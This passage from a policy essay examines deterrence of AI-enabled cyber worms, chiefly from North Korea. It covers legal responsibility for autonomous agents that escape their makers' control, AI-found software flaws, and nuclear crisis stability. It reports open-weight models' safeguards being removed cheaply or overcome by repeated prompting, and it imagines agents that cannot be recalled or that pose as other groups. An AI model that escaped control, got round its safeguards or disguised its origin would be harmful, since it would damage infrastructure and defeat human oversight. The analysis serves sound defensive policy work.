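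The sum was tiny, but the freeze clearly hurt North Korea, which boycotted nuclear talks over it and made the money's return a condition of progress. North Korea also tested its first nuclear device while the money was still frozen, and it shut down its main reactor in July 2007, a month after getting the money back. The gains from the freeze came from the offer to undo it, which suits bargaining over a reactor better than deterring the release of a worm.

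Repeating that success would be harder now. The United States has charged and sanctioned Chinese traders who laundered North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency, but the laundering has continued. North Korea has also gained a second patron in Russia, which in March 2024 vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. That June, the two countries signed a treaty promising military help if either came under attack. China can still do North Korea great harm, but Russia can now reduce that harm.

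### What the United States and NATO have threatened

In 2017, the Defense Science Board thought the United States could not stop Russia or China from mounting a catastrophic cyberattack and so had to rely heavily on the threat of punishment. It wanted the United States to deny two regional powers, Iran and North Korea, the ability to mount such an attack, with the threat of punishment as an addition. It compared this with the American aim of denying both countries the ability to attack with nuclear weapons. That comparison is less reassuring now because North Korea has since tested missiles with the range to reach the American mainland.

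The board's advice was not binding. In the current American strategy, dated March 2026, the White House promises not to confine its responses to the "cyber" realm and to use "all instruments of national power" to impose heavier consequences for aggression. It also promises to deny criminals "financial exit and safe haven". The strategy does not specify which attacks would bring which response. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six parts resembles earlier policy. The White House's *National Cyber Strategy* of 2018 already cited sanctions, indictments and public blame as achievements.

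The administration backs its warning by citing two military operations that had cyber support: the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Neither operation was a response to a cyberattack. The examples are also more likely to impress Iran's leaders than North Korea's, because North Korea has nuclear weapons and the two countries targeted did not.

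American policy also leaves open a nuclear response. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* said the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States might use nuclear weapons could include significant non-nuclear attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure. A commentator for the Nuclear Threat Initiative read this as covering cyberattacks, especially on nuclear command systems, and feared that officials would stretch it to "rather workaday scenarios". The 2022 review kept the option of answering a non-nuclear strategic attack with nuclear weapons.

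That is still the policy, although a new review of nuclear strategy is under way. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that two senior officials said in August that the declared conditions for using nuclear weapons would not change. One of them, the Pentagon's policy chief Elbridge Colby, wants more limited nuclear options because a president might refuse to order a larger strike whose consequences were out of proportion to the dispute. He was talking about war in general, but a president would have even more reason to refuse such a strike in response to a computer worm.

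NATO's position on cyberattacks is deliberately vague. Article 5 of its treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, and since 2014 the alliance has held that a cyberattack could qualify. Defense Daily's *NATO Agrees To New Cyber Defense Policy* (2021) reports that members agreed that year to decide case by case whether one does. NATO (2025) declared itself ready to use the "full range of capabilities" against cyber threats, and *The Ankara Summit Declaration* reaffirmed Article 5 in July 2026. Even if the allies invoked Article 5, each would choose its own contribution, which need not be military. Article 5 also doesn't cover South Korea, the most likely target of a North Korean attack, because it is not a NATO member.

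Eisenmann (2025), in *The Lawful Losers*, explains the case for vagueness, which keeps an opponent from working out exactly how much it can get away with and leaves governments free to decide. But opponents may take it for hesitation, and NATO's record gives them some reason to. In 2019 NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that a cyberattack on one member could count as an attack on all, and ITPro's *WannaCry-style cyber attack could trigger full NATO response, says Secretary General* tied his warning to WannaCry. NATO had not invoked Article 5 when WannaCry disrupted British hospitals. Albania, another member, considered asking NATO to invoke it after the Iranian cyberattack of 2022 but decided against it.

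### When would a threat of force be believable?

States have used force against hackers, but only in wars they were already fighting. Two such strikes hit groups that could not threaten nuclear retaliation. An American drone killed Junaid Hussain, a hacker for the Islamic State, in Syria in 2015. In May 2019, during an exchange of fire with Hamas, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed the group's hackers.

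North Korea can respond to punishment outside cyberspace with military force. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 nuclear warheads, and its conventional artillery can hit the Seoul area. The Defense Science Board did not consider massive retaliation a credible response to a limited cyberattack by nuclear-armed Russia or China, and the same reasoning now applies to North Korea.

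North Korea's nuclear weapons also complicate the advice to aim at leaders. A law it passed in September 2022 provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers Kim Jong Un's command of the country's nuclear forces, so the threat that would frighten him most is also the most dangerous to carry out. Striking his hackers would be no easier, since many of them work in China or Russia.

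These weapons do not protect North Korea from every use of force. A nuclear reply to a small strike, or to the seizure of a cargo ship, would invite the destruction of Kim's government, so his threat is also hard to believe. But an American president would have to be confident that Kim saw it that way before ordering either one, and few would take that risk over stolen or damaged data.

Deaths could change that calculation. Hurel and Mott asked how Britain and its allies could deter a repeat of a cyberattack that had put lives at risk for a sustained period. They think a government might choose, or feel compelled, to treat such an attack like an armed one, and that political will and context matter more than any list of responses. *Cyberterrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which about 1,800 people in the United States,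 Britain and Israel saw invented news reports. Only lethal cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019) that Americans in a survey experiment were more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects, which complicates threats to answer a cyberattack with force. Real deaths may also be harder to recognize than those described in an experiment. In June 2024 a criminal group's ransomware disrupted blood tests at London hospitals, and one hospital trust took a year to confirm that the delays had contributed to a patient's death. If a worm killed people by delaying their treatment, the anger that makes a threat of force believable might come only long afterwards.

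Force is thus a plausible punishment for a worm that visibly kills many people, but not for theft or spying. The makers of a self-propagating AI tool, however, may not know which kind of attack they are starting. If they expect another WannaCry, they will expect another mild response, and the threat of a harsher one will not deter them, even if the tool later shuts down intensive care units.

A government could narrow this gap by declaring that it would punish the release of an uncontrollable agent, regardless of the damage. Neither the March 2026 strategy nor NATO's stated position does this. But the threat would be hard to carry out after a release that did little harm, and would then be a weaker deterrent.

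### Can a state disown an agent it has lost control of?

A government whose agent had caused a disaster might plead that it never intended the result, but this would be a weak defense in law. The main rules are the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them widely. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own agencies even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. No international court has ruled on a program that acted outside its instructions, but it would be odd if a state were responsible for an officer who broke orders and not for the software he released.

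Article 23 excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet its obligations. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation or if it had accepted the risk. A government that deliberately released a self-copying agent would normally fail on both grounds. A government would have a better case if criminals had stolen the agent, because the thieves' acts would not be its own, but it might still face complaints that it had guarded the agent badly.

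Precautions would matter to such a complaint, and records could too. Just Security recommends that senior officials authorise high-risk operations on the basis of written risk assessments, and that agencies build in fail-safe mechanisms. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, point out that thousands of agents may act for one person or organisation without anything to identify whose they are, and discuss proposals for verifiable agent identities and logs of each action. Good logs could help an honest government prove that an incident was an accident, but a government planning a secret attack would hardly want to keep them.

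A state that pleads accident has a stronger case on a different legal question, which rule it broke. The ban on intervening in another country's affairs covers only coercion, so a worm aimed at South Korea that reached Spain by mistake may not have broken that ban, although it could still have violated Spanish sovereignty.

Intent might also affect the right to use force in self-defence, which requires an armed attack. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the International Court of Justice rejected an American claim of self-defence against Iran, partly because the United States had not shown that certain attacks were aimed specifically at it. The Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought only the scale and effects of an operation mattered. Eisenmann observes that the manual's NATO origins and lack of United Nations endorsement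 limit its authority.

A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it and repair the harm. If it refuses, the victim state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps such as suspending a treaty obligation. These must be proportionate, involve no force, and aim to make the responsible state comply rather than punish it. A state that cannot recall its agent could still hand over the source code, describe the agent's weaknesses and pay compensation.

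There is a partial precedent for making a state pay for damage done by a machine it no longer controls. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor fell out of control and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. A treaty on space objects made the launching state liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault. No such treaty exists for software, and a cyber agent may be harder to trace to a state than the satellite was.

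A state that releases a worm can hope that nobody will be sure who did it. If it claims to have lost control of the worm, it admits the release and gives up that doubt, which is its best protection. Russia denied any involvement in NotPetya rather than claiming that the worm had escaped its control. A confession would make sense mainly after other governments had already decided who was responsible and were considering force. Claiming an accident and offering to help stop the agent might then persuade them to accept compensation instead.

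## Can defence deter where punishment cannot?

Compensation comes only after the damage, and a government with little to lose may doubt that anyone will force it to pay. Deterrence by denial works before an attack by lowering the attacker's expected gain, which matters as much to a state with few networks as to one with many.

In the simple model, the low-dependence state expects a gain of 10 and a cost of 5.6 from an attack, so the victim's defences would have to cut that gain by 44 percent to deter it. If the chance of punishment fell from 0.6 to 0.1, the expected cost would fall to 1.6, and defences would have to cut the gain by 84 percent. The victim must therefore rely more on its defences when an attack is harder to trace.

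Those figures rest on the assumption that punishment stays the same however little harm the worm does. In practice, governments respond more mildly to smaller attacks. If punishment and blowback shrank in proportion to the gain, the gain would still outweigh them, and the state would release a weak worm as readily as a strong one. Denial therefore deters only if the state also loses something whose value does not shrink with the damage. Its exploits are one example, because a worm exposes them however far it spreads. A chain of three or four elite exploits would cost $3 million to $28 million at brokers' prices.

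The near-disappearance of worms after 2004 is the best historical evidence for denial. Nobody knows how many hackers gave up and how many tried and failed, but better security protected users either way. Lohn examines the claim that successful defence does not discourage cyber attackers. Even if that is true, defence can still limit what they achieve.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

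In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected defenders early access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for this software.

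| Stage, by 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released patch | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. Some of those reports may have been wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without outside review.

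*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never replied. He adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither count covers what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. Those uncounted repairs may matter more for stopping worms, because elite exploits target very common software, much of which large companies make.

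Organisations must then install the patches. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help with patching, which a small hospital could not do. Hendrix and Faler also suggest that hurried patching contributed to a series of outages in November, though the link is unproven for most of them.

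A patch can help attackers, because they can find the flaw by comparing the old and new code. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Mythos produced demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Faster patching can therefore leave the users who are slowest to update in more danger for a time.

So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws that AI has found. Of the 442 credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of only two that attackers have exploited. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November, British officials had not seen exploitation rise in step with the discoveries. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing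 ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that these attackers combined hacking software with cheap open models and exploited familiar weaknesses. Finding new flaws does little to stop such attacks.

### Is a four-month head start enough?

Halstead and Righetti asked survey respondents how much two policies would reduce the risk of a worm causing more than $10 billion in damage. Respondents again assumed that AI helps moderately skilled hackers make elite exploits, and compared each policy with releasing the model openly and without safeguards.

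Under one policy, companies would keep the model on their own servers and train it to refuse harmful requests. Under the other, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security testers would get an unrestricted version four months before everyone else could download it.

The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Many expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled hackers, since a capable state could get around them or steal the model. Several doubted that four months was long enough to patch so much software. Others argued that the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit. The survey's sample was small, and the answers predate Mythos.

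A later model release offers a rough test of the survey's four-month figure. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On that schedule, anyone could download the model less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos. Defenders thus got slightly more than four months, and two months later most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

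The interval has stayed about the same since. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. The paper describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach that level on AISI's new ranges, though neither model completed the hardest one.

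Safeguards restrain attackers much less when a model's weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. When one open model refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers kept asking until it complied. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Removal isn't always necessary, since CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards already allowed it to help develop exploits.

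Restrictions on the newest closed models still delay North Korea's or Iran's access to a given level of skill, by perhaps five months. The delay helps only defenders who use it to install patches.

### The machines that stay unprotected

A defender has to protect hospitals, water companies and small firms, because a worm can spread through any that have fallen behind on security. If owners had patched 90 percent of the 400 million machines that EternalBlue worked on, 40 million would have remained vulnerable, more than 170 times as many as WannaCry infected. Firewalls would have shielded many of them, but the number still exposed could have been large.

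Defence can stop a worm without protecting every machine. Suppose that each infected machine would infect R others if none were protected. The worm dies out once the protected share exceeds 1 − 1/R, because each infection then causes fewer than one more on average. This threshold is 80 percent if R is 5 and 95 percent if R is 20.

AI could raise R, because a worm that changes its method may get past a patch that would stop an ordinary one. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend putting more effort into detection, for example with decoy systems that attract AI agents and record how they work.

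The formula also assumes that protected machines are spread evenly, but they are not. Hospitals connect to other hospitals, and often run the same outdated equipment on small budgets. A worm could die out among banks but keep spreading among clinics.

Adoption of defences is slow mostly because of money and organisation. Lohn notes that small organisations cannot afford large security teams or the best specialists, and that state and local bodies run much of America's infrastructure. An industry commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap AI hacking tools to do the most harm to industrial controls, cameras and building systems, whose owners rarely patch them and may not know what they have. In Britain, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of "tech on the cheap". Free help is not always enough either. Woollacott's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK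 firms* (2026) reports that infrastructure operators still need to use what is on offer.

Microsoft's change to Windows in 2004 worked because users did not have to do anything. Automatic updates could protect many small firms in the same way. They are riskier for a water pump or a hospital scanner, because a faulty update could stop the machine.

How much it matters that some organisations are poorly defended depends on what the attacker wants. A North Korean group trying to rob a particular exchange must get past that exchange's defences, so good security there can deny it the money. A government that wanted to disrupt South Korea could instead attack whichever hospitals and utilities were easiest to enter.

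### Separated networks and manual operation

Where an owner cannot patch a machine, it may still be possible to limit the damage from a break-in. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing infrastructure networks into separate parts, so that an agent that reaches a water plant's controls cannot move on to the power grid. They also want operators to keep records and recovery plans offline and to be able to run equipment by hand.

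The Toronto experiment supports the first measure, since its designers said basic internal barriers would have greatly limited their worm. Evidence for manual operation comes from Ukraine, where Russian hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015. Staff restored it within about six hours by driving to substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand, although the control systems took months to repair. Power might have stayed off longer in a more automated grid with fewer trained staff.

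Backups help only if a worm cannot reach them, and Maersk's crucial backup survived NotPetya only by luck. Manual work is also slower, so a hospital using paper records can treat emergencies but will probably cancel routine appointments.

A government can demonstrate its resilience publicly, which gives resilience one advantage over a cyber weapon as a deterrent. A public exercise in restarting a grid by hand reveals little sensitive information and could persuade an opponent that an attack would cause hours of disruption rather than weeks.

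Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that none of this advice is new. Operators have neglected it because it costs money and they trusted their existing defences. A private water company pays for its own manual controls, but much of the benefit goes to its customers and to the country, which becomes better able to deter attacks. Companies will therefore tend to spend too little unless governments subsidise the work or require it.

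### Disrupting attackers continuously

Repair and resilience leave the first move to the attacker. In *Cyber Persistence Theory*, Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that a state should take the initiative itself, an approach known as persistent engagement. Networks keep rivals in constant contact, so a state that waits to punish lets its opponents accumulate small gains that never justify a war. The state should keep closing openings its opponents might use and disrupting their operations. The three present this as an alternative to deterrence because it removes opportunities and does not depend on changing the opponent's mind. US Cyber Command adopted the approach in 2018.

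Low digital dependence gives a state little protection against defensive measures, because its hackers still need servers, accounts and tools even if its factories are offline. US Cyber Command sends teams to search the networks of governments that invite them, as it did in Albania after the Iranian attack of 2022. Defenders elsewhere can then block the tools those teams find.

There is little evidence that pressure has had a lasting effect on North Korea. The 2017 operation against its intelligence agency was temporary, and the country's largest thefts all came after 2018. Supporters of such pressure can reply that North Korea might have stolen more without it, but nobody can test that.

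A self-propagating tool would be particularly hard to disrupt after its release. In January 2025, American officials announced that the FBI had removed a version of PlugX, Chinese spying software that spread on USB sticks, from about 4,200 American computers. Infected machines regularly contacted an internet address to which French partners had gained access. The FBI worked with them to send the software's own self-delete command over that connection. A worm that carried its own AI model might never contact an outside server, so defenders would have no such channel.

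Cyber Command would therefore have to find the makers and disrupt their work while they were still building or testing the tool. According to Dubber and Lazar, Fischerkeller and his co-authors treat AI as a natural development of the existing contest. That view is reasonable for an agent that people still direct, but less so for one that its makers cannot recall.

### Should defenders depend less on networks?

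A country could also reduce the attacker's gain by relying less on networks. In the earlier example, where the gain is proportional to the victim's dependence, the victim would have to cut its dependence from 0.9 to about 0.5 to deter the low-dependence attacker.

Giving up digital technology would cost far too much. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis valued the American digital economy at about $2.6 trillion in 2022, so losing even 1 percent of it would cost $26 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti think AI-assisted exploits might add $1 billion to $10 billion a year to worm damage worldwide. Their range counts only economic harm, but the 1 percent loss is more than twice their highest figure.

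An organisation can reduce its dependence on digital systems without using them less. A hospital that can switch to paper depends less on its computers, even if it uses them every day. Similarly, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, partly because of concern about cyberattacks on satellite navigation, but ships kept their electronic systems.

The cheapest step may be to disconnect equipment that never needed to be online. After the December 2026 tests, the NCSC advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If a water plant disconnects an industrial controller like the ones Iranian hackers altered, an engineer may have to visit the site to adjust it. Such visits would cost little for one plant but a lot for a company with thousands of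 remote pumps.

Fallbacks would also make a defender's threats to retaliate more believable, because a government that could keep its hospitals and power stations running if the attacker released a second worm would have less reason to hold back from punishing the first attack.

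## Would autonomous agents make crises between unequal sides less stable?

Good fallbacks also give a government less reason to strike first in a crisis, because it can withstand a cyberattack. Each side has to guess what the other is about to do, often with little time, and may act on that guess.

Unequal dependence gives the two sides different reasons to strike early. Schneider argued that the weaker side may want to cripple its opponent's networks at the start. The dependent side may want to destroy an autonomous agent, or kill the people who would release it, before either can act.

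### When would the dependent side strike first?

A short calculation with invented numbers shows what this decision depends on. Suppose a dependent state fears that its opponent will release an agent that would do W units of damage, and estimates the chance of a release as f. Attacking first would bring it losses of K, including those from the fighting that would follow. The attack would destroy the agent with probability s. If the attack failed, the opponent would certainly release the agent.

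Waiting then costs fW on average, and striking costs K + (1 − s)W. Striking is the cheaper choice if

f > K/W + 1 − s

| Situation | K | s | W | Strike if f exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.4 |
| The opponent could still recall the agent early | 8 | 0.8 | 10 | 1.0 (never) |
| The agent has already scattered copies abroad | 8 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.9 |
| The opponent can reply with nuclear weapons | 40 | 0.8 | 40 | 1.2 (never) |

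In the starting case, the state strikes once it thinks a release is more than 40 percent likely. If it could bargain for an early recall and so limit the damage to 10, it would gain nothing by striking first, even if certain of a release. If nobody can recall the agent, the state loses that reason to wait.

The agent would be hard to destroy by hacking because the opponent's low digital dependence leaves few networks through which to reach it. The dependent state would probably have to bomb it instead, which raises K. The United States and Israel have shown that they will bomb Iran. Against North Korea, K includes the risk of nuclear war, so a first strike would be hard to justify however likely the agent's release seemed.

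The formula treats f as fixed, but an opponent that expects an attack has a reason to release its agent before losing it. This raises f, which makes the attack more likely. The pressure is greatest when the agent is stored on a single server at home or depends on a software flaw that someone may soon fix. A state with copies hidden abroad would have less reason to hurry.

Attackers in recent wars have not consistently struck networks first. Small Wars Journal (2026) compares three of these wars. Russian cyberattacks came before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and gave early warning of it. Hamas began its cyberattacks twelve minutes after its assault on Israel on 7 October 2023. In June 2025, Israel appears to have waited several days after its first air strikes on Iran before launching a major cyberattack. Starting with a cyberattack may give an attacker a head start, but it may also warn the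 target.

### Why cyber conflict has stayed limited

Erica and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) that cyber operations seldom make crises worse and may even calm them. Operations with strategic effects are hard to plan, unreliable and limited in the harm they do. Secrecy also gives leaders time to think before they respond when they can plausibly avoid naming the attacker.

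The historical record mostly supports them. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 11 of them, about 4 percent, produced even a temporary political concession, and in all 11 cases the attacker also used other means, such as sanctions or military threats. About a third of the 272 operations drew a cyber response within a year. Most responses were minor, such as defacing a website, and few were more severe than the original attack.

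The 4 percent figure is a poor guide to how well a serious threat would work, because most of the operations were spying or minor disruption, and spying usually isn't meant to win a concession. But the figure suggests that a government in a crisis should not expect much from hacking alone.

Because real crises are rare and governments keep their decisions secret, researchers also use wargames. Schneider, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, reviewed games held at the US Naval War College from 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. Players used cyber operations in much the same way even when the adversary and the intensity of the crisis changed. The Monkey Cage (2018) describes other games in which players tended to use military, economic or diplomatic measures before cyber ones. Authoritarian governments in those games turned to cyber measures 35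 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for democracies. This difference is a reason to worry about North Korea and Iran only if the players understood how such governments behave.

The game most relevant to unequal crises concerned nuclear command, the people and networks through which leaders control nuclear weapons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran it with 580 players in 115 teams for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a disputed region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

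The researchers varied whether teams had a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command, with a high probability of stopping it from launching, and whether teams learned that the neighbour could do the same to them.

| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Could hack the neighbour, not exposed itself | 41% | 21% |
| Could hack the neighbour, also exposed | 38% | 11% |
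| Exposed only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, fear of being hacked did not make teams strike first, and many players on the "exposed only" teams said it made them more cautious. Teams that were confident they could hack the other side made the riskiest choices.

The "exposed only" teams were in a similar position to a dependent state, and the teams in the top row to a low-dependence state with a powerful cyber weapon. The game therefore suggests that an overconfident attacker is more dangerous than a frightened victim. The evidence is thin, though. If the teams were evenly divided, 21 percent was about six teams. The two fictional states were also equal in everything except hacking, and the researchers deliberately made the hacking tool more powerful than a real one is likely to be.

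*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) points out that the neighbour followed a script and that a team's choices in the first scenario did not affect the second. Such a game can show a team's first reaction to a threat, but not a spiral in which each side responds to the other. Jensen and Valeriano's own game, which had more than 250 players, has the same limit. They varied whether the crisis included a cyberattack and whether players could answer with one. Players who chose cyber responses mostly did so to calm the conflict.

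In a newer game called Tantalus, players competed against each other. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports results from 394 games with 1,090 players. Each player chose an action, heard any threats from the others, and could then change the plan. Threats were as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional one, although threats of cyber retaliation worked less well than nuclear threats. Players rarely tried to deter cyberattacks, apparently because they thought them inevitable. A government that did the same would give up a chance to prevent the release of an autonomous agent.

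### Conditions under which restraint could fail

In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) accept that cyber operations have usually relieved pressure. A leader who feels compelled to act can choose one instead of an air strike, as President Trump did in June 2019. But they think this holds only in relative peace, or when both sides strongly want to limit the conflict.

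Healey and Jervis describe three ways cyber weapons could stop relieving pressure. Cyberattacks could themselves cause a crisis as states take bigger risks with networks their rivals cannot do without. A crisis with other causes could make governments willing to use cyber weapons they had held back. And if war seemed likely anyway, each side would be tempted to use its cyber weapons early, while they still worked and the other side was unprepared. Healey and Jervis call this last change the "escalation inversion", because the weapons that had relieved pressure would now add to it.

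Their main evidence is that cyber conflict has grown more intense. The US military's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. Everything digital grew over those years, which could explain the increase, but they reply that attackers also became bolder with the same techniques. In 2008, foreign hackers broke into both American presidential campaigns and only collected information, whereas in 2016 Russia published the emails it stole.

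Kreps and Schneider found that Americans are slower to escalate after a cyberattack. Healey and Jervis also worry that an attacker who expects a mild response may launch an attack that it would otherwise have avoided. North Korea has some reason to expect a mild response, since it suffered little for WannaCry.

No known crisis has followed the path they fear. The United States and Israel chose to go to war with Iran in 2026, and cyber operations supported that decision rather than causing it. But the record of restraint is a weak guide to an acute crisis. The Atlantic Council lists the core attributes of a crisis as high strategic stakes, time pressure and a real probability of war. Much of the record comes from spying and harassment in calmer conditions.

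### What autonomy adds

Autonomous agents would weaken several of the restraints that Lonergan and Lonergan describe. An agent that could find its own way into the right networks within hours would spare a government the months of preparation that a serious cyberattack usually needs. With such an agent, Iran, which seems to have lacked prepared access in 2026, might have been able to choose whether to escalate with a serious cyberattack.

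The speed of autonomous agents could also leave leaders too little time to think. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that defenders now face attacks that run at the pace of an AI model, and are automating their own responses. If a defender's system were allowed to strike back at the apparent source, it could widen a conflict before any official knew about the strike. A purely defensive system would carry less of this risk. Agents also do not always act quickly, as the slow spread of the Toronto worm showed.

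Uncertainty about who carried out an attack can calm a dispute when the victim wants an excuse to do nothing. In an acute crisis, the victim is more likely to blame the opponent from which it already expects an attack. An agent could make it easier to blame the wrong party by imitating another group's language, working hours or even methods. A criminal group or a third country might then set off a war between two states that had both been holding back.

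Failed recall creates a problem at the end of a crisis as well as at the beginning. A government can normally show good faith by halting its attacks, but if its agent keeps shutting down hospitals after a ceasefire, the other side cannot easily tell whether the government has lost control or is cheating. Each new outage would strengthen those who wanted to resume fighting. Blowback might eventually give both governments a reason to cooperate against the agent, but a state that depends less on digital systems would have less reason to do so.

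### Three routes to a nuclear crisis

The greatest danger comes from networks that carry both conventional and nuclear military messages. Research on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" compares three ways an agent's attack might lead to a nuclear crisis.

| What the agent attacks | What autonomy changes | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian systems, such as banks and hospitals | More severe disruption | Governments would probably have time to calm the crisis |
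| Physical infrastructure, such as ports and power grids | More destructive effects | A state willing to do this is probably already prepared for conventional war |
| Military systems linked to nuclear command | More frequent attacks and a greater risk of spillover | The victim may have too little time to learn what the attacker intended |

They expect little change in deliberate escalation, in which a government knowingly crosses into armed conflict. A government with powerful agents would still have strong reasons to avoid war and would usually have ways to talk to its opponent.

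Inadvertent escalation is the greater concern. Agents would make attacks on military systems cheaper and so more common, which would raise the chance of one reaching the wrong network. Agents' failures are also harder to predict than those of conventional malware. A government that found an intruder near its nuclear command systems during a crisis might mistake the intrusion for the start of a disarming attack. A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, which leaves almost no time to investigate.

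These judgements have no probabilities attached, and the second fits a closely directed agent better than a worm. A state that deliberately destroys a port may well be ready for war, but if a state's worm reaches the port by accident, both that state and the port's owner may be unprepared for war.

Senior officials have called the cyber threat to American nuclear command "fairly minimal", partly because much of its equipment is old and has few connections to other systems. The United States is replacing that equipment with more connected technology. A state with good intelligence could tell its agent which American networks to avoid, but North Korea probably knows much less about them than China or Russia does. A North Korean worm might therefore be more likely to reach a nuclear command network unintentionally.

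North Korea's own nuclear command may be in greater danger. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Schneider argues that a network's structure affects how a cyberattack could lead to nuclear use. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker can disable much of it by taking out one hub. If the nuclear network is separate from the conventional one, the attacker can also be more confident of hitting the right target. This combination creates the strongest incentive for deliberate nuclear use, while networks that mix nuclear and conventional traffic raise the risk of inadvertent or accidental use.

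Schneider thinks it would take little to make a new nuclear power such as North Korea use its weapons first if it feared losing control of them. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law permits a pre-emptive strike if its leaders judge that a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is coming. The exposed teams in her wargame were more restrained than this suggests, but they faced an equal opponent, whereas North Korea faces a much stronger one.

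North Korea's isolation protects its economy from a cyberattack, but it may also make the country's leaders more alarmed by an intrusion into the few military networks they rely on. Earlier American operations against its missile tests did not lead to escalation, but human operators ran them outside a war. An autonomous American agent that spread from a test range into a launch network during a crisis could look like the first step in disarming the country.

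### The cyber dead hand

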